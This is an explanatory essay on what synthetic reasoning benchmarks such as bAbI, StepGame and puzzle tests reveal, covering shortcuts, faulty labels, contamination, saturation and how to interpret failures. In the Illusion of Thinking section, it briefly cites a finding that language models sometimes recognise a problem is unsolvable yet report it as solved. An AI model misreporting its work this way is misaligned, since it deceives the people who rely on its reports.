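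A program can score 100% on bAbI task 1 while ignoring the verbs. It only has to find the latest sentence that names the person in the question and answer with the place at the end of it. This rule always works on the task because all five sentence templates start with a person and end with a place. With four people and six places, the templates produce only 120 different sentences. But the rule would answer "bathroom" after "Mary is no longer in the bathroom", and it would miss any move where the person is called "she". bAbI covers negation and pronouns in other tasks, so the shortcut matters most when someone treats a perfect score on task 1 alone as evidence that a model understands stories.

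Other tasks contain patterns that are harder to spot. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, looked for them by making either the question or the story uninformative. In one version of the data, they paired each story with a random question but kept the original answer. In another, they kept the question and randomised the story. They then trained and tested a memory network on each version.

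| Accuracy (%) | Intact data | Question only | Story only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting fact | 100 | 18 | 53 |
| Two supporting facts | 100 | 17 | 86 |
| Three supporting facts | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| Yes/no questions | 100 | 50 | 48 |
| Counting | 94 | 48 | 85 |
| Pronouns for two people | 94 | 18 | 94 |
| Size | 93 | 91 | 53 |
| Motives | 100 | 70 | 100 |

On the task with two supporting facts, the network found the right place 86% of the time without knowing which object the question was about. From the question alone it scored 17%, the same as guessing among six places. Kaushik and Lipton do not identify the pattern, but the generator may tend to produce questions about an object that someone has just moved. On the size task, the question alone was nearly enough, perhaps because each object, such as a chocolate or a suitcase, is about the same size in every story. The yes/no task did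 not have this problem, since both reduced versions gave chance accuracy.

These results show that shortcuts are available, but not that a network given the intact data uses them. Results on the intact data are also a weak baseline for some tasks. On the task with three supporting facts, the network did worse with the real questions than with random ones, so it evidently learned that task badly. Still, by the paper's count, the story alone was enough for more than half of the answers on 14 of the 20 tasks. In the same kind of test on SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, a stronger network's word-overlap score fell from 79.1 to 14.8 without the question and to 4.0 without the passage. Program-generated benchmarks are evidently no more resistant to shortcuts than those written by people.

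Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017), in *Recurrent Relational Networks*, came across a related oddity. Their network represents every sentence as a vector h and works in steps. In each step, every pair of sentences exchanges a message, and each sentence adds up the messages it receives and updates its vector:

mᵢⱼ = f(hᵢ, hⱼ), and then hⱼ ← g(hⱼ, xⱼ, Σᵢ mᵢⱼ),

where xⱼ is the original encoding of sentence j, and f and g are small networks learned in training. One step compares sentences only in pairs, so a question with three supporting facts should need more than one. Yet a single step was enough to solve all twenty tasks.

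Later papers, including Shi and colleagues' on StepGame, cite this as proof that bAbI needs no multi-hop reasoning. Palm and colleagues were more careful, writing that the network may have exploited superficial correlations, but that it may also have packed all the pairwise information into the 128 numbers that reach its output layers and finished the reasoning there. Their other experiments show that the number of steps can matter. A one-step version solved no Sudoku puzzles, while a 32-step version solved 94.1% of the hardest ones. They also designed a puzzle to avoid simple correlations, in which a solver starts at one of eight coloured shapes and repeatedly jumps to the nearest shape not yet visited. Questions with six or seven jumps were still easier than those with four or five, presumably because outlying shapes tend to come last.

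### Two samples of the same problems

A designer can change the generator to remove a shortcut, but some regularities come from the subject matter itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* with logic problems about a person called Alice. Each problem lists some facts ("Alice is happy") and some rules ("If smart and cautious, sad"), and asks whether another adjective follows. A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives, which have no meaning beyond the rules, and a proof takes at most six steps.

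Before training BERT, a twelve-layer language model from 2018, they set its weights by hand to show that a network of this size can solve every such problem, with one layer for each step of deduction. Any failure after training would therefore not be due to lack of capacity.

They then generated problems in two ways. The "rules first" method selects facts and rules at random and computes what follows. The "labels first" method randomly selects which adjectives will be true, then selects facts and rules consistent with that. Both methods can produce any problem in the space, but with different probabilities. Each training set came from a pool of 560,000 problems.

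| Accuracy (%) by depth of proof | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on rules first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Trained on rules first, tested on labels first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Trained and tested on labels first | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Trained on labels first, tested on rules first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

BERT's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 53% when the test problems came from a different sampler than the training problems. The laws of logic are the same in both samples, so a model that applied them would not show this drop. BERT's high score on matching training and test sets is therefore not evidence that it learned deduction. Training on both samples together did not solve the problem. That model scored 95.6% at depth six on new problems from the mixture, but 55.2% on a variant of labels-first sampling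 with more alternative proofs per problem.

A model can score well partly by using the number of rules as a clue to the answer. An extra rule can make more adjectives provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer "true". In the rules-first sample, 49.9% of problems with 38 rules were true, compared with 92.7% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues removed this clue by discarding problems until true and false were about equally common for every number of rules up to 80. At depth six, the model trained on the original sample scored 95.5% on that sample but 88.3% on the balanced one, so it had been relying on the clue. A model trained on the balanced sample did better on the labels-first sample, scoring 68.1% compared with 57.3% for the model trained on the original.

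Removing every such clue is impractical, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a share p of the problems with some feature are true. To keep as many problems with that feature as before, half of them false, the generator has to produce about

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many problems in total. Of the problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, so k is about 5.5. If the rules also have a certain average length, the share rises to 97.5% and k to 20. With exactly 58 rules as well, it is 99.1% and k is 56. Combining clues makes them more reliable, and the more reliable they are, the more it costs to remove them.

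The usual test set comes from the same sampler as the training set, so it cannot show whether a model has learned the sampler's patterns instead of the skill. This problem applies most directly to models trained on hundreds of thousands of examples from one generator. An already trained model that is given five examples in its prompt has little chance to learn those patterns, unless its developer trained it on the same generator.

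### New combinations of familiar parts

Tamari and colleagues changed the structure of the test more deliberately. They wrote a new generator for the bAbI world, Dyna-bAbI, in which a configuration file sets a task's concept set C of events, wordings and questions. Their training tasks have concept sets C₁, C₂ and so on, and the test set satisfies

C_test = C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ …, but C_test ≠ Cᵢ for every i.

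The training data contains every element but not every combination of elements. In the original tasks, for example, pronouns appear only in stories about people moving around. In a story that mixes tasks, "he" may pick up the milk, and finding the milk requires working out who "he" is.

One study compared five models trained on the original bAbI data: two networks built for bAbI (EntNet and STM), a general question-answering network (BiDAF), and two language models already trained on large amounts of text (RoBERTa and T5).

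| Accuracy (%) | EntNet | STM | BiDAF | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven original tasks | 96.8 | 99.4 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Mixture of two tasks | 72.0 | 67.6 | 97.2 | 98.7 | 98.1 |
| Mixture of seven tasks | 22.2 | 26.7 | 30.5 | 57.7 | 49.6 |

The mixed questions are harder for reasons besides their novelty. Tamari and colleagues filtered out easy questions, so those in the mixture of seven tasks require 2.5 supporting facts on average, compared with 1.7 in the training data. The original training data also have gaps. In the two tasks where people hand over objects, no question is about where anyone is, so a network cannot learn from them that the giver and the receiver must be in the same place.

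To see whether more such questions would help, they added every possible question about the location of people and objects to the original stories. This tripled the training data for the seven tasks to 190,000 questions and raised T5's accuracy on the mixture from 50% to 72%. A much smaller set of 17,000 questions, chosen so that questions with few and many supporting facts were equally common, raised it to 96%, even though T5 had still not seen the combinations of pronouns with other events in training. T5 could therefore learn most of the skill, but its near-perfect score on the original tasks had not shown whether it had done so.

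With twelve tasks, the varied training data brought T5 only to 85%. It could answer "Where is John?" correctly and then reply "maybe" when asked whether John was in that place, apparently because another sentence in the story left someone's location uncertain. A reader with a stable picture of the story would answer both questions consistently.

Shi and colleagues similarly compared benchmarks by training six networks on bAbI's positional reasoning task and, separately, on StepGame stories of one to five hops without distractors. The StepGame tests had distractors and up to ten hops.

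| Accuracy (%) | bAbI positional reasoning | StepGame, 1 hop | 5 hops | 10 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational network | 97.3 | 22.6 | 11.5 | 11.3 |
| Recurrent relational network | 97.8 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 11.7 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.6 | 45.1 | 13.5 | 11.7 |
| STM | 97.8 | 53.4 | 15.1 | 11.8 |
| TPR-RNN | 97.6 | 70.3 | 24.8 | 12.7 |
| TP-MANN (their own) | 99.9 | 85.8 | 31.3 | 21.5 |

The networks score almost the same on bAbI, but on one-hop StepGame they range from 23% to 86%, where guessing among the nine possible answers gives about 11%. The bAbI scores therefore clearly did not show a general ability to learn spatial relations from text. StepGame has more relations, more varied wording and more entities, and it adds distractors, so the comparison does not isolate a cause. But much of the loss must come from something other than chaining, because accuracy is already low at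 one hop, where there is nothing to combine.

### Wrong labels

StepGame has a defect that affects all these scores. Its generator labels each item with the intended relation, even when the printed sentence expresses a different one. Li and colleagues checked all 214 templates and found that 14 do not match the intended relation. One template for placing A below B prints "B presents below A". Another relates an entity to itself ("A is diagonally left and above A") and so omits the other entity. A third, which places one entity above and to the right of another, is also used for "lower right" and "upper left".

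Longer stories are more likely to contain at least one faulty sentence. If each sentence is independently faulty with probability q, a story of k sentences contains at least one faulty sentence with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Estimating q from the one-hop items gives 0.0764, and this value also fits the longer stories closely. The table also includes results from Yang and colleagues, who used GPT-3 as a reader with an exact solver and came close to the results of a perfect reader.

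| Share of items (%) | 1 hop | 2 hops | 5 hops | 10 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a faulty sentence, no distractors | 7.6 | 15.0 | 32.5 | 54.3 |
| Predicted by 1 − (1 − 0.0764)ᵏ | 7.6 | 14.7 | 32.8 | 54.8 |
| With a faulty sentence, with distractors | 20.4 | 30.2 | 57.1 | 74.2 |
| Where GPT-3 with the solver disagrees with the label, with distractors | 7.4 | 10.1 | 7.1 | 11.7 |

Distractors raise the share because they add sentences, each of which may be faulty. These shares are upper bounds on how often a perfect reader would be marked wrong, because a faulty sentence does not always lead to a wrong label. The faulty sentence may be a distractor, or it may belong to the main chain but lie outside the stretch between the two entities in the question. Even a fault within that stretch may leave the answer unchanged, because the answer gives only a direction. For example, if three steps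 to the right become two to the right and one to the left, the end point is still to the right.

The bound becomes looser as stories get longer. The generator picks the two entities at random from the k + 1 in the chain, so they are (k + 2)/3 steps apart on average, or four steps in a ten-hop story. With q = 0.0764, about 26% of ten-hop items have a faulty sentence between the two entities, while 54% have one somewhere in the chain. Consistent with this, the solver disagrees with 7.4% of labels at one hop, almost exactly the share of faulty sentences, and with only 11.7% at ten hops.

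The same calculation means that a "ten-hop" score largely measures performance on shorter problems. *QSTRBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about space and time, notes that StepGame's hardest level requires up to ten steps, not always ten. Researchers still report results by these levels, as *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (2026) does for models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

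Wrong labels usually lower the score of a model that reads correctly, so a very high score can be suspicious. If 7.6% of one-hop labels contradict the text, a model that reads every sentence correctly should score about 92%. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, a system called SynSup scored 98.6%, so it must have matched most of the wrong labels. It could have learned them from the training data, which use the same templates.

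### New items from a familiar template

Treating a high score as evidence of the skill also assumes that the model has not seen the test items before. Benchmarks generated from small worlds are likely to repeat items. Shi and colleagues found that 23.2% of the test items in bAbI's positional reasoning task also occur in its training set. For path finding, they compared only the question and the sentences needed to answer it, and 80.2% of these combinations also appeared in the training set. StepGame largely avoids this problem because it has far more possible stories. It has only 10,400 possible one-hop problems, not counting the choice of template, but more than 23 million two-hop problems. Shi and colleagues found overlap only at one hop, amounting to 1.09% of items.

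The concern is wider for finished models because their training data may include the benchmark itself. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this *contamination*. In test-data contamination, the training data includes the test items or near copies, so the model can recall the answers. In task contamination, it includes many other examples of the same task. A model trained on three school maths problems of a certain type may have to reason about the fourth, but one trained on ten thousand may solve the next by following a familiar pattern.

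A generator can counter test-data contamination by producing new items for every test. *BeyondBench* (2025) did this for 101 models, using problems ranging from elementary to computationally intractable and accepting any valid solution where several exist. There is evidence that new items prevent recall. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions by asking models to reconstruct a wrong option they had not been shown. The question and the right answer do not determine how a wrong option is worded, so reconstructing it suggests that the model remembers it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on established benchmarks. They still succeeded on some new questions, possibly because the options followed a pattern.

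New items do not prevent task contamination, because a model can still learn the template. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured this with MuSR, a set of mystery stories that a language model writes around a generated tree of facts. They split 250 stories into halves, regenerated one half with the same underlying logic but different details, and trained Olmo 3, a model with openly available training data, on the new versions. Accuracy on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Training on exact copies of the first half helped about as much, while training on texts that were similar only in topic had almost no effect.

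A 20-point gain on unseen stories shows that the model learned something, possibly how to solve mysteries better. Spiesberger and colleagues think the gain is shallow because accuracy on another set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%, but they acknowledge that this evidence is weak. Guessing gives 24% on those puzzles, so they may have been too hard for the model to show any improvement. The training stories also came with worked solutions by a stronger model, which may have taught it a useful method. Finding out whether the gain is shallow or the model became better at solving mysteries would require a related test on which it already scores well above chance.

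They also tested a more realistic proportion of regenerated stories, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with them. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models were 10 to 11 points more accurate on the unseen half than when trained on ordinary examples alone. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the model trained without the stories getting worse. They extrapolated the proportion from programming problems and found no MuSR-like stories in the parts of Olmo 3's training data they searched.

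Familiarity with a template did not always help on logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's training data already contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of puzzles about houses and their occupants. The Olmo team has since corrected this. Further training on exact copies of half the puzzles raised accuracy on the other half from 36.9% to 43.4%. Training on reworded puzzles brought no gain, and training on puzzles altered by shuffling, substitution and paraphrasing all at once lowered accuracy to 28.4%. These figures are hard to interpret because the model had already seen many of the "unseen" puzzles in its earlier training.

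### When every model scores near the top

Once the leading models all score close to the maximum, a benchmark can no longer tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call this *saturation* and measure it from the scores of the top five models. Let s₁ be the best score, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of test items. Their index is

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n].

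R measures the gap between the scores relative to the statistical noise, so S is close to 1 when the gap is negligible. With 10,000 items and scores of 99% and 98%, R is 0.58 and S is 0.71, which counts as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks examined, 29 had an S of at least 0.7.

The √n is meant to keep very large benchmarks from looking unsaturated merely because of their size. The standard formula for sampling error uses n, which would make R ten times as large in this example and S practically zero. Akhtar and colleagues report that switching to n leaves the ranking of benchmarks largely intact but moves more than 80% of them into a different category. This matters for synthetic benchmarks because their designers can generate as many items as they like. A one-point difference between two models can then be statistically certain and still be weak evidence of which one reasons better,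 especially if wrong labels cause most of the remaining errors.

The 14 templated benchmarks in the sample did not differ significantly in saturation from the other 46. Fully synthetic benchmarks had low saturation, but they were also recent, and older benchmarks tend to be more saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be good news, since top scores on a valid test may mean that models have mastered the task. That interpretation rests on the same assumptions about shortcuts, labels and familiar items as for any other high score. Generating more items with the same settings cannot settle whether models have mastered the task, but changing their structure can. BiDAF and RoBERTa both scored almost 100% on the seven original bAbI tasks, but their scores differed by 27 points on Tamari and colleagues' mixture of the same tasks.

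## What a failure on a simple task shows

Because a high score can come from a shortcut, a low score may look like safer evidence. A system that cannot say where the football is after three short sentences will presumably not follow a novel. Weston and colleagues defended bAbI on these grounds. They accepted that a learner that solves all the tasks may still be far from full reasoning, but argued that a learner that fails one of them will probably also fail real-world tasks that require the same kind of reasoning. They therefore called the tasks a prerequisite for full language understanding.

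The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The task requires skill S and nothing else that is hard.
2. The system failed because it lacks S.
3. Some natural tasks also require S.
4. Therefore, the system will fail those natural tasks.

This modest conclusion leaves open how many natural tasks require S, and whether a system that learns to pass the test will improve at anything else. Weston and colleagues wrote that their tasks should complement real data, not replace it, and that a method that does well on all twenty must still prove useful on real data.

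In this argument, a failure also counts as stronger evidence than a success, which is true only under certain conditions. Let e be the chance that a system with the skill fails anyway, perhaps because of a confusing format, and let s be the chance that a system without the skill passes anyway, perhaps through a shortcut. By Bayes' rule, a failure multiplies the odds that the system lacks the skill by (1 − s)/e, and a pass multiplies the odds that it has the skill by (1 − e)/s. With s = 0.3 and e = 0.05, a failure multiplies the odds by 14 and a pass by about 3. If e rises to 0.5, the factors are 1.4 and 1.7, and neither result is strong evidence. When e and s are both below one half, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass only if e is smaller than s.

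### Failures with other causes

Several things can raise e. Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question. Answer formats can cause similar failures in language models. A model that cannot reply in the required form may still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

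A capable system can also fail because its output is too long. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) counts replies that reach the token limit before giving an answer, and notes that neither a cut-off reply nor a refusal is evidence that the model could not solve the problem. Several Claude models refused so often on the first attempt that the experimenters tested a second version of each.

Sometimes a model fails an item because the item itself is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Generated items can also be wrong, as StepGame's incorrect templates show. A generator can repeat one mistake in thousands of items, making a capable model appear to have a consistent weakness.

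### Failures of learning methods and of finished models

Weston and colleagues' argument was about learners, and some of their own results show how much a learner's failure can reveal. The original memory network scored 100% when asked where a person was, but only 47% when asked whether the person was in a given place, which is no better than guessing. Weston and colleagues traced this to the network's linear scoring function. Choosing between "yes" and "no" requires matching the question, the supporting fact and the answer together, which a linear function cannot do. With a nonlinear function, the network scored 100%.

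Word order caused a similar failure. "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?" contain the same words, and a network that ignored their order scored about 70% on such questions. A version that also used three-word sequences scored 100%. In both cases a specific change to the method removed the failure, so the cause is fairly certain. The unimproved network would presumably also have failed on natural questions that depend on the same distinctions.

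Other failures had more to do with the amount of data. The best memory network failed at counting until it was trained on more questions, which shows that the method learns counting slowly when it starts from scratch. The failure does not show that a system built with the same method and trained on far more text could not count.

When a model is tested without being trained on the benchmark, the number of training questions doesn't matter, but unfamiliar answer conventions, such as bAbI's "maybe", matter more. Its failure is therefore more likely to reflect how the question was asked, whereas a failure by a model trained on the benchmark is more likely to reflect the amount of training data.

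### Natural tasks that do not need the skill

A system that lacks a skill may still succeed at natural tasks that seem to require it, because ordinary prose repeats information that a bAbI story would usually state only once. A news report might say that a minister flew from Paris to Rome on Monday, and mention three sentences later that she was speaking in Rome. A system that cannot track movements could use the later statement to answer where she was.

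Models can also answer from background knowledge instead of reasoning, since natural text rarely uses invented names. Most models can say which country the Louvre is in without combining any facts from the text. Some may even remember the question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and found signs that 13.8% of its questions had leaked into training data. Changing the surface form of questions lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics, so some of their success evidently depended on familiar wording.

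The prediction therefore covers only natural tasks that offer no such alternative, and someone has to identify them. In *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026), two reviewers examine 50 items from each benchmark and reject any that a person could reasonably solve without the skill being tested. The same check could identify the natural questions that a system should fail if it lacks the skill. Many natural questions can probably be answered without the skill, which may be one reason bAbI and natural benchmarks rank learning methods so differently.

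### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), started a public argument about what failures on simple puzzles mean. The researchers tested reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer, on four puzzles whose size N could be increased without changing the rules. As in a synthetic benchmark, a program sets up the problem and checks the answer, but here the answer is a whole list of moves.

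In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

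| Puzzle | Fewest moves | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, N disks | 2ᴺ − 1 | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping, N checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, N pairs | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World, N blocks | Depends on the arrangement | 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As the puzzle size N grew, each model's accuracy declined and then dropped to nearly zero. Near that point, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, although most were well below their output limit. Standard models, which do not write long reasoning, did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, fell behind on medium ones and also failed on large ones. Including a solution algorithm in the prompt did not help with the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping.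 Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models do not develop generalizable reasoning beyond a certain complexity.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the collapse came mainly from the experiment's design. Anthropic's model Claude Opus wrote most of the reply, which raises three objections, about output length, impossible puzzles and the form of the answer.

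**Output length.** A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens, so a full solution for N disks takes about 10 × (2ᴺ − 1). That is 2,550 tokens for 8 disks, 40,950 for 12 and 81,910 for 13. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model can write out a solution for 13 disks. But accuracy collapsed at 7 or 8 disks, where a full solution fits easily within the limit. An earlier version of Lawsen's reply assumed that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step, which would have put the limit at 6 or 7 disks and explained the collapse. After commenters pointed out that models do not do this, Lawsen argued instead that they choose to stop early, and cited an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

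Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the first error typically came around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks, and within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves with 10 disks. A model that understood the pattern but stopped writing would leave an unfinished list with no mistakes. The early errors are good evidence against deliberate stopping as the main cause, though some replies may still have ended that way.

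Small, random slips do not explain the collapse either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost perfectly. If that means 95% of the time, and every move had the same independent chance of being right, that chance would be 0.95^(1/31), or about 0.998, and the model would solve the eight-disk puzzle about 66% of the time. Its accuracy there was close to zero, so its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew. In one comparison, it made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

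**Impossible puzzles.** In the original River Crossing experiment, the boat held three people in every puzzle with more than three pairs. Lawsen pointed out that puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution with a boat that size, so the experiment had counted models as failing to reason when they failed to solve unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles from the revised version. Lawsen adds that the models lost marks for correctly recognizing that the puzzles were unsolvable, but gives no examples of such replies. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found that models sometimes notice that a problem has no solution and still report it as solved.

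The correction does not change the most surprising River Crossing result. Models mostly failed the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made only about four valid moves before its first error. Neither output length nor impossibility can explain this. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training. If so, the failure reflects unfamiliarity with the puzzle more than a limit on the number of steps a model can handle.

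**The form of the answer.** Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. Most of the programs were correct, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that programs for this puzzle are so common that a model could reproduce one from memory. They also argue that letting models use code tests something different, as allowing a calculator would in an exam on doing integrals by hand.

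These results conflict less than the argument suggests. If the models already knew the algorithm, they could write it as a program, and including it in the prompt would not help them. But they could not carry it out for hundreds of moves without a mistake. So for the Tower of Hanoi, the models lacked the skill of long, exact execution in text, and the failure predicts trouble with natural tasks that require it, such as a long calculation without a computer. It predicts much less about a model that can write and run code. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles cover only a narrow range of reasoning tasks.

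Failure on a simple task can also depend on the model's settings, as happened in Blocks World. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. To test whether this randomness caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, so that it always chose the most likely token. It then failed with as few as 4 blocks, whereas with the usual randomness it did not fail until 30. Anyone who had tested it only at temperature zero might have concluded that it could not rearrange four blocks. The prompt also asked for the *fewest* moves, which is much harder to guarantee than a valid solution, although Lawsen notes that the grader accepted any valid one.

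All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their collapse points do not establish limits for the systems of late 2026.

### Models that fail only sometimes

The prerequisite argument treats a skill as something that a system either has or lacks. The best current models rarely fail easy questions outright, but they do fail some of them some of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for these occasional failures. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote its starting questions themselves, so it is not a synthetic benchmark, but it is relevant here because the questions are meant to be easy for people and to test one ability each.

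Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of a starting question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on every one of four attempts.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. They answered at least one version of every question correctly, but on average they answered all versions correctly for 86% of questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) calls the difference between these two rates the *reliability gap*.

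If errors were independent, a model that got 97% of answers right would get all sixteen right in only 61% of families (0.97¹⁶), rather than the observed 86%. The errors must therefore cluster in a minority of families, where the models are wrong fairly often. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that small error rates can add up until a model fails most multi-step tasks. With independent errors and 97% accuracy per step, this would happen at 23 steps. If errors cluster instead, a model may complete a long natural task that avoids its weak spots but fail early on one that does not.

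The exam supports the case for easy tests, since a single-try score of 97% hides weaknesses that repeated questions reveal. But it does not measure how often models fail at everyday tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five slightly older models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the exam favors questions that are hard for models. It also reveals more about vision than about reasoning from text, as 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image.

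### Controls that make a failure informative

An experimenter can lower e, the chance that a capable system fails anyway, by ruling out other causes one at a time.

A human baseline shows whether readers understand the question as its designer intended. For Humanity's First Exam, at least three of four human raters had to answer each starting question correctly. Faisal reports that the raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, below the best models, so occasional errors on these questions are not unique to models. Small baselines deserve caution. The human score of 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of over 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, comes from nine people, and the statement on its website that people outperform every tested model is now crossed out.

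People also make mistakes. *FlowBench* (2026) contains spatial questions about scenes in which something moves. On its real scenes, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category, and people did especially badly at judging whether objects lay within a certain distance. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people who got a simple question wrong were only moderately consistent when they answered it again. A fair comparison requires giving people and models the same instructions, but *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that people often get practice trials that models do not.

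A solver check establishes that every item has an answer and that the recorded answer is right. Shojaee and colleagues had a simulator that could check whether a proposed move was legal, but not whether the puzzle had a solution. A simple search could have checked that, because with six pairs there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 ways to place the twelve people and the boat on the two banks, and a computer can go through them in moments.

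Testing a task in several formats helps show whether a model lacks the skill or only struggles with one way of expressing the answer. If a model fails to list the moves for the Tower of Hanoi but can write a program that solves it, the model has learned the method. If it can also name the correct next move from any position, it probably fails because it loses track of the long sequence. A model that fails in every format more likely lacks the skill.

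An easier version of an item shows whether the model understands the instructions. *Spatial-IQ* (2026), which asks about structures made of blocks, first gives models a single object, two stacked objects and a cube of eight. Its designers expect perfect scores on these and treat any miss as a defect in the prompt. This is reasonable when strong models pass, as they did here, but a weak model could fail because it can't do the task.

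The easier version must also be a real test. River Crossing with two pairs is a poor control for the puzzle with three, because Shojaee and colleagues' prompt includes a complete solution for two pairs to illustrate the answer format, and a model could copy it. A better control would keep three pairs and start the puzzle a few moves from the end. If a model solves that version but fails when it starts from the beginning, it can follow the rules and the format, and its difficulty is more likely to be in planning.

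## Ambiguities of ordinary language that generated text leaves out

A generator writes each sentence to express a fact it has already stored, so the sentence has one intended meaning. A reader has to infer the fact from the sentence, and in ordinary language the same sentence can express different facts. When bAbI's generator prints "Mary left the football", the sentence means that she dropped it, because "left" is one of the four words the generator uses for the command *drop*. In a newspaper, the same sentence could mean that Mary walked out of a match.

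Bayes' rule makes the difference precise. For a sentence s and a possible meaning m,

P(m | s) ∝ P(s | m) × P(m).

To interpret an ambiguous sentence, a reader can consider how likely a writer with a given meaning in mind would be to write that sentence, and how plausible that meaning is in the situation. In the bAbI benchmark, normally only one stored fact could have produced a given sentence at its place in the story, so a reader can ignore plausibility. In natural text, plausibility often determines which meaning is right. The computer scientist Terry Winograd gave an example in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" are the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" are the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader needs to know something about councils and protests to tell who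 "they" are.

### Conventions in bAbI stories

Weston and colleagues called their tasks noiseless and wrote that a person who can read the language could get every answer right, but that reader must also adopt some unstated conventions. The table shows five, each with a shortened bAbI story and an ordinary passage in which the convention fails.

| bAbI story | Recorded answer | Convention | Ordinary passage where it fails |
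|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel was in the kitchen. Then he went to the studio. | Daniel is in the studio | A pronoun refers to whoever the preceding sentence names | Daniel waited for John. John's train was late. In the end he went home alone. |
| Mary travelled to the garden. Mary dropped the football. Mary journeyed to the kitchen. | The football is in the garden | Things stay where someone last put them | Mary left her bicycle unlocked at the station on Friday. She came back for it on Monday. |
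| John is either in the classroom or the playground. | John is not in the office | John is not in any place that the story does not mention for him | John is at work. (Is he in the kitchen? He may be, if he is a cook.) |
| Sheep are afraid of wolves. Gertrude is a sheep. | Gertrude is afraid of wolves | A general statement covers every member of the group | Ducks lay eggs. Gerald is a duck. |
| Lily is a swan. Lily is white. Greg is a swan. | Greg is white | One example settles the colour of the whole kind | Lily is a cat. Lily is white. Greg is a cat. |

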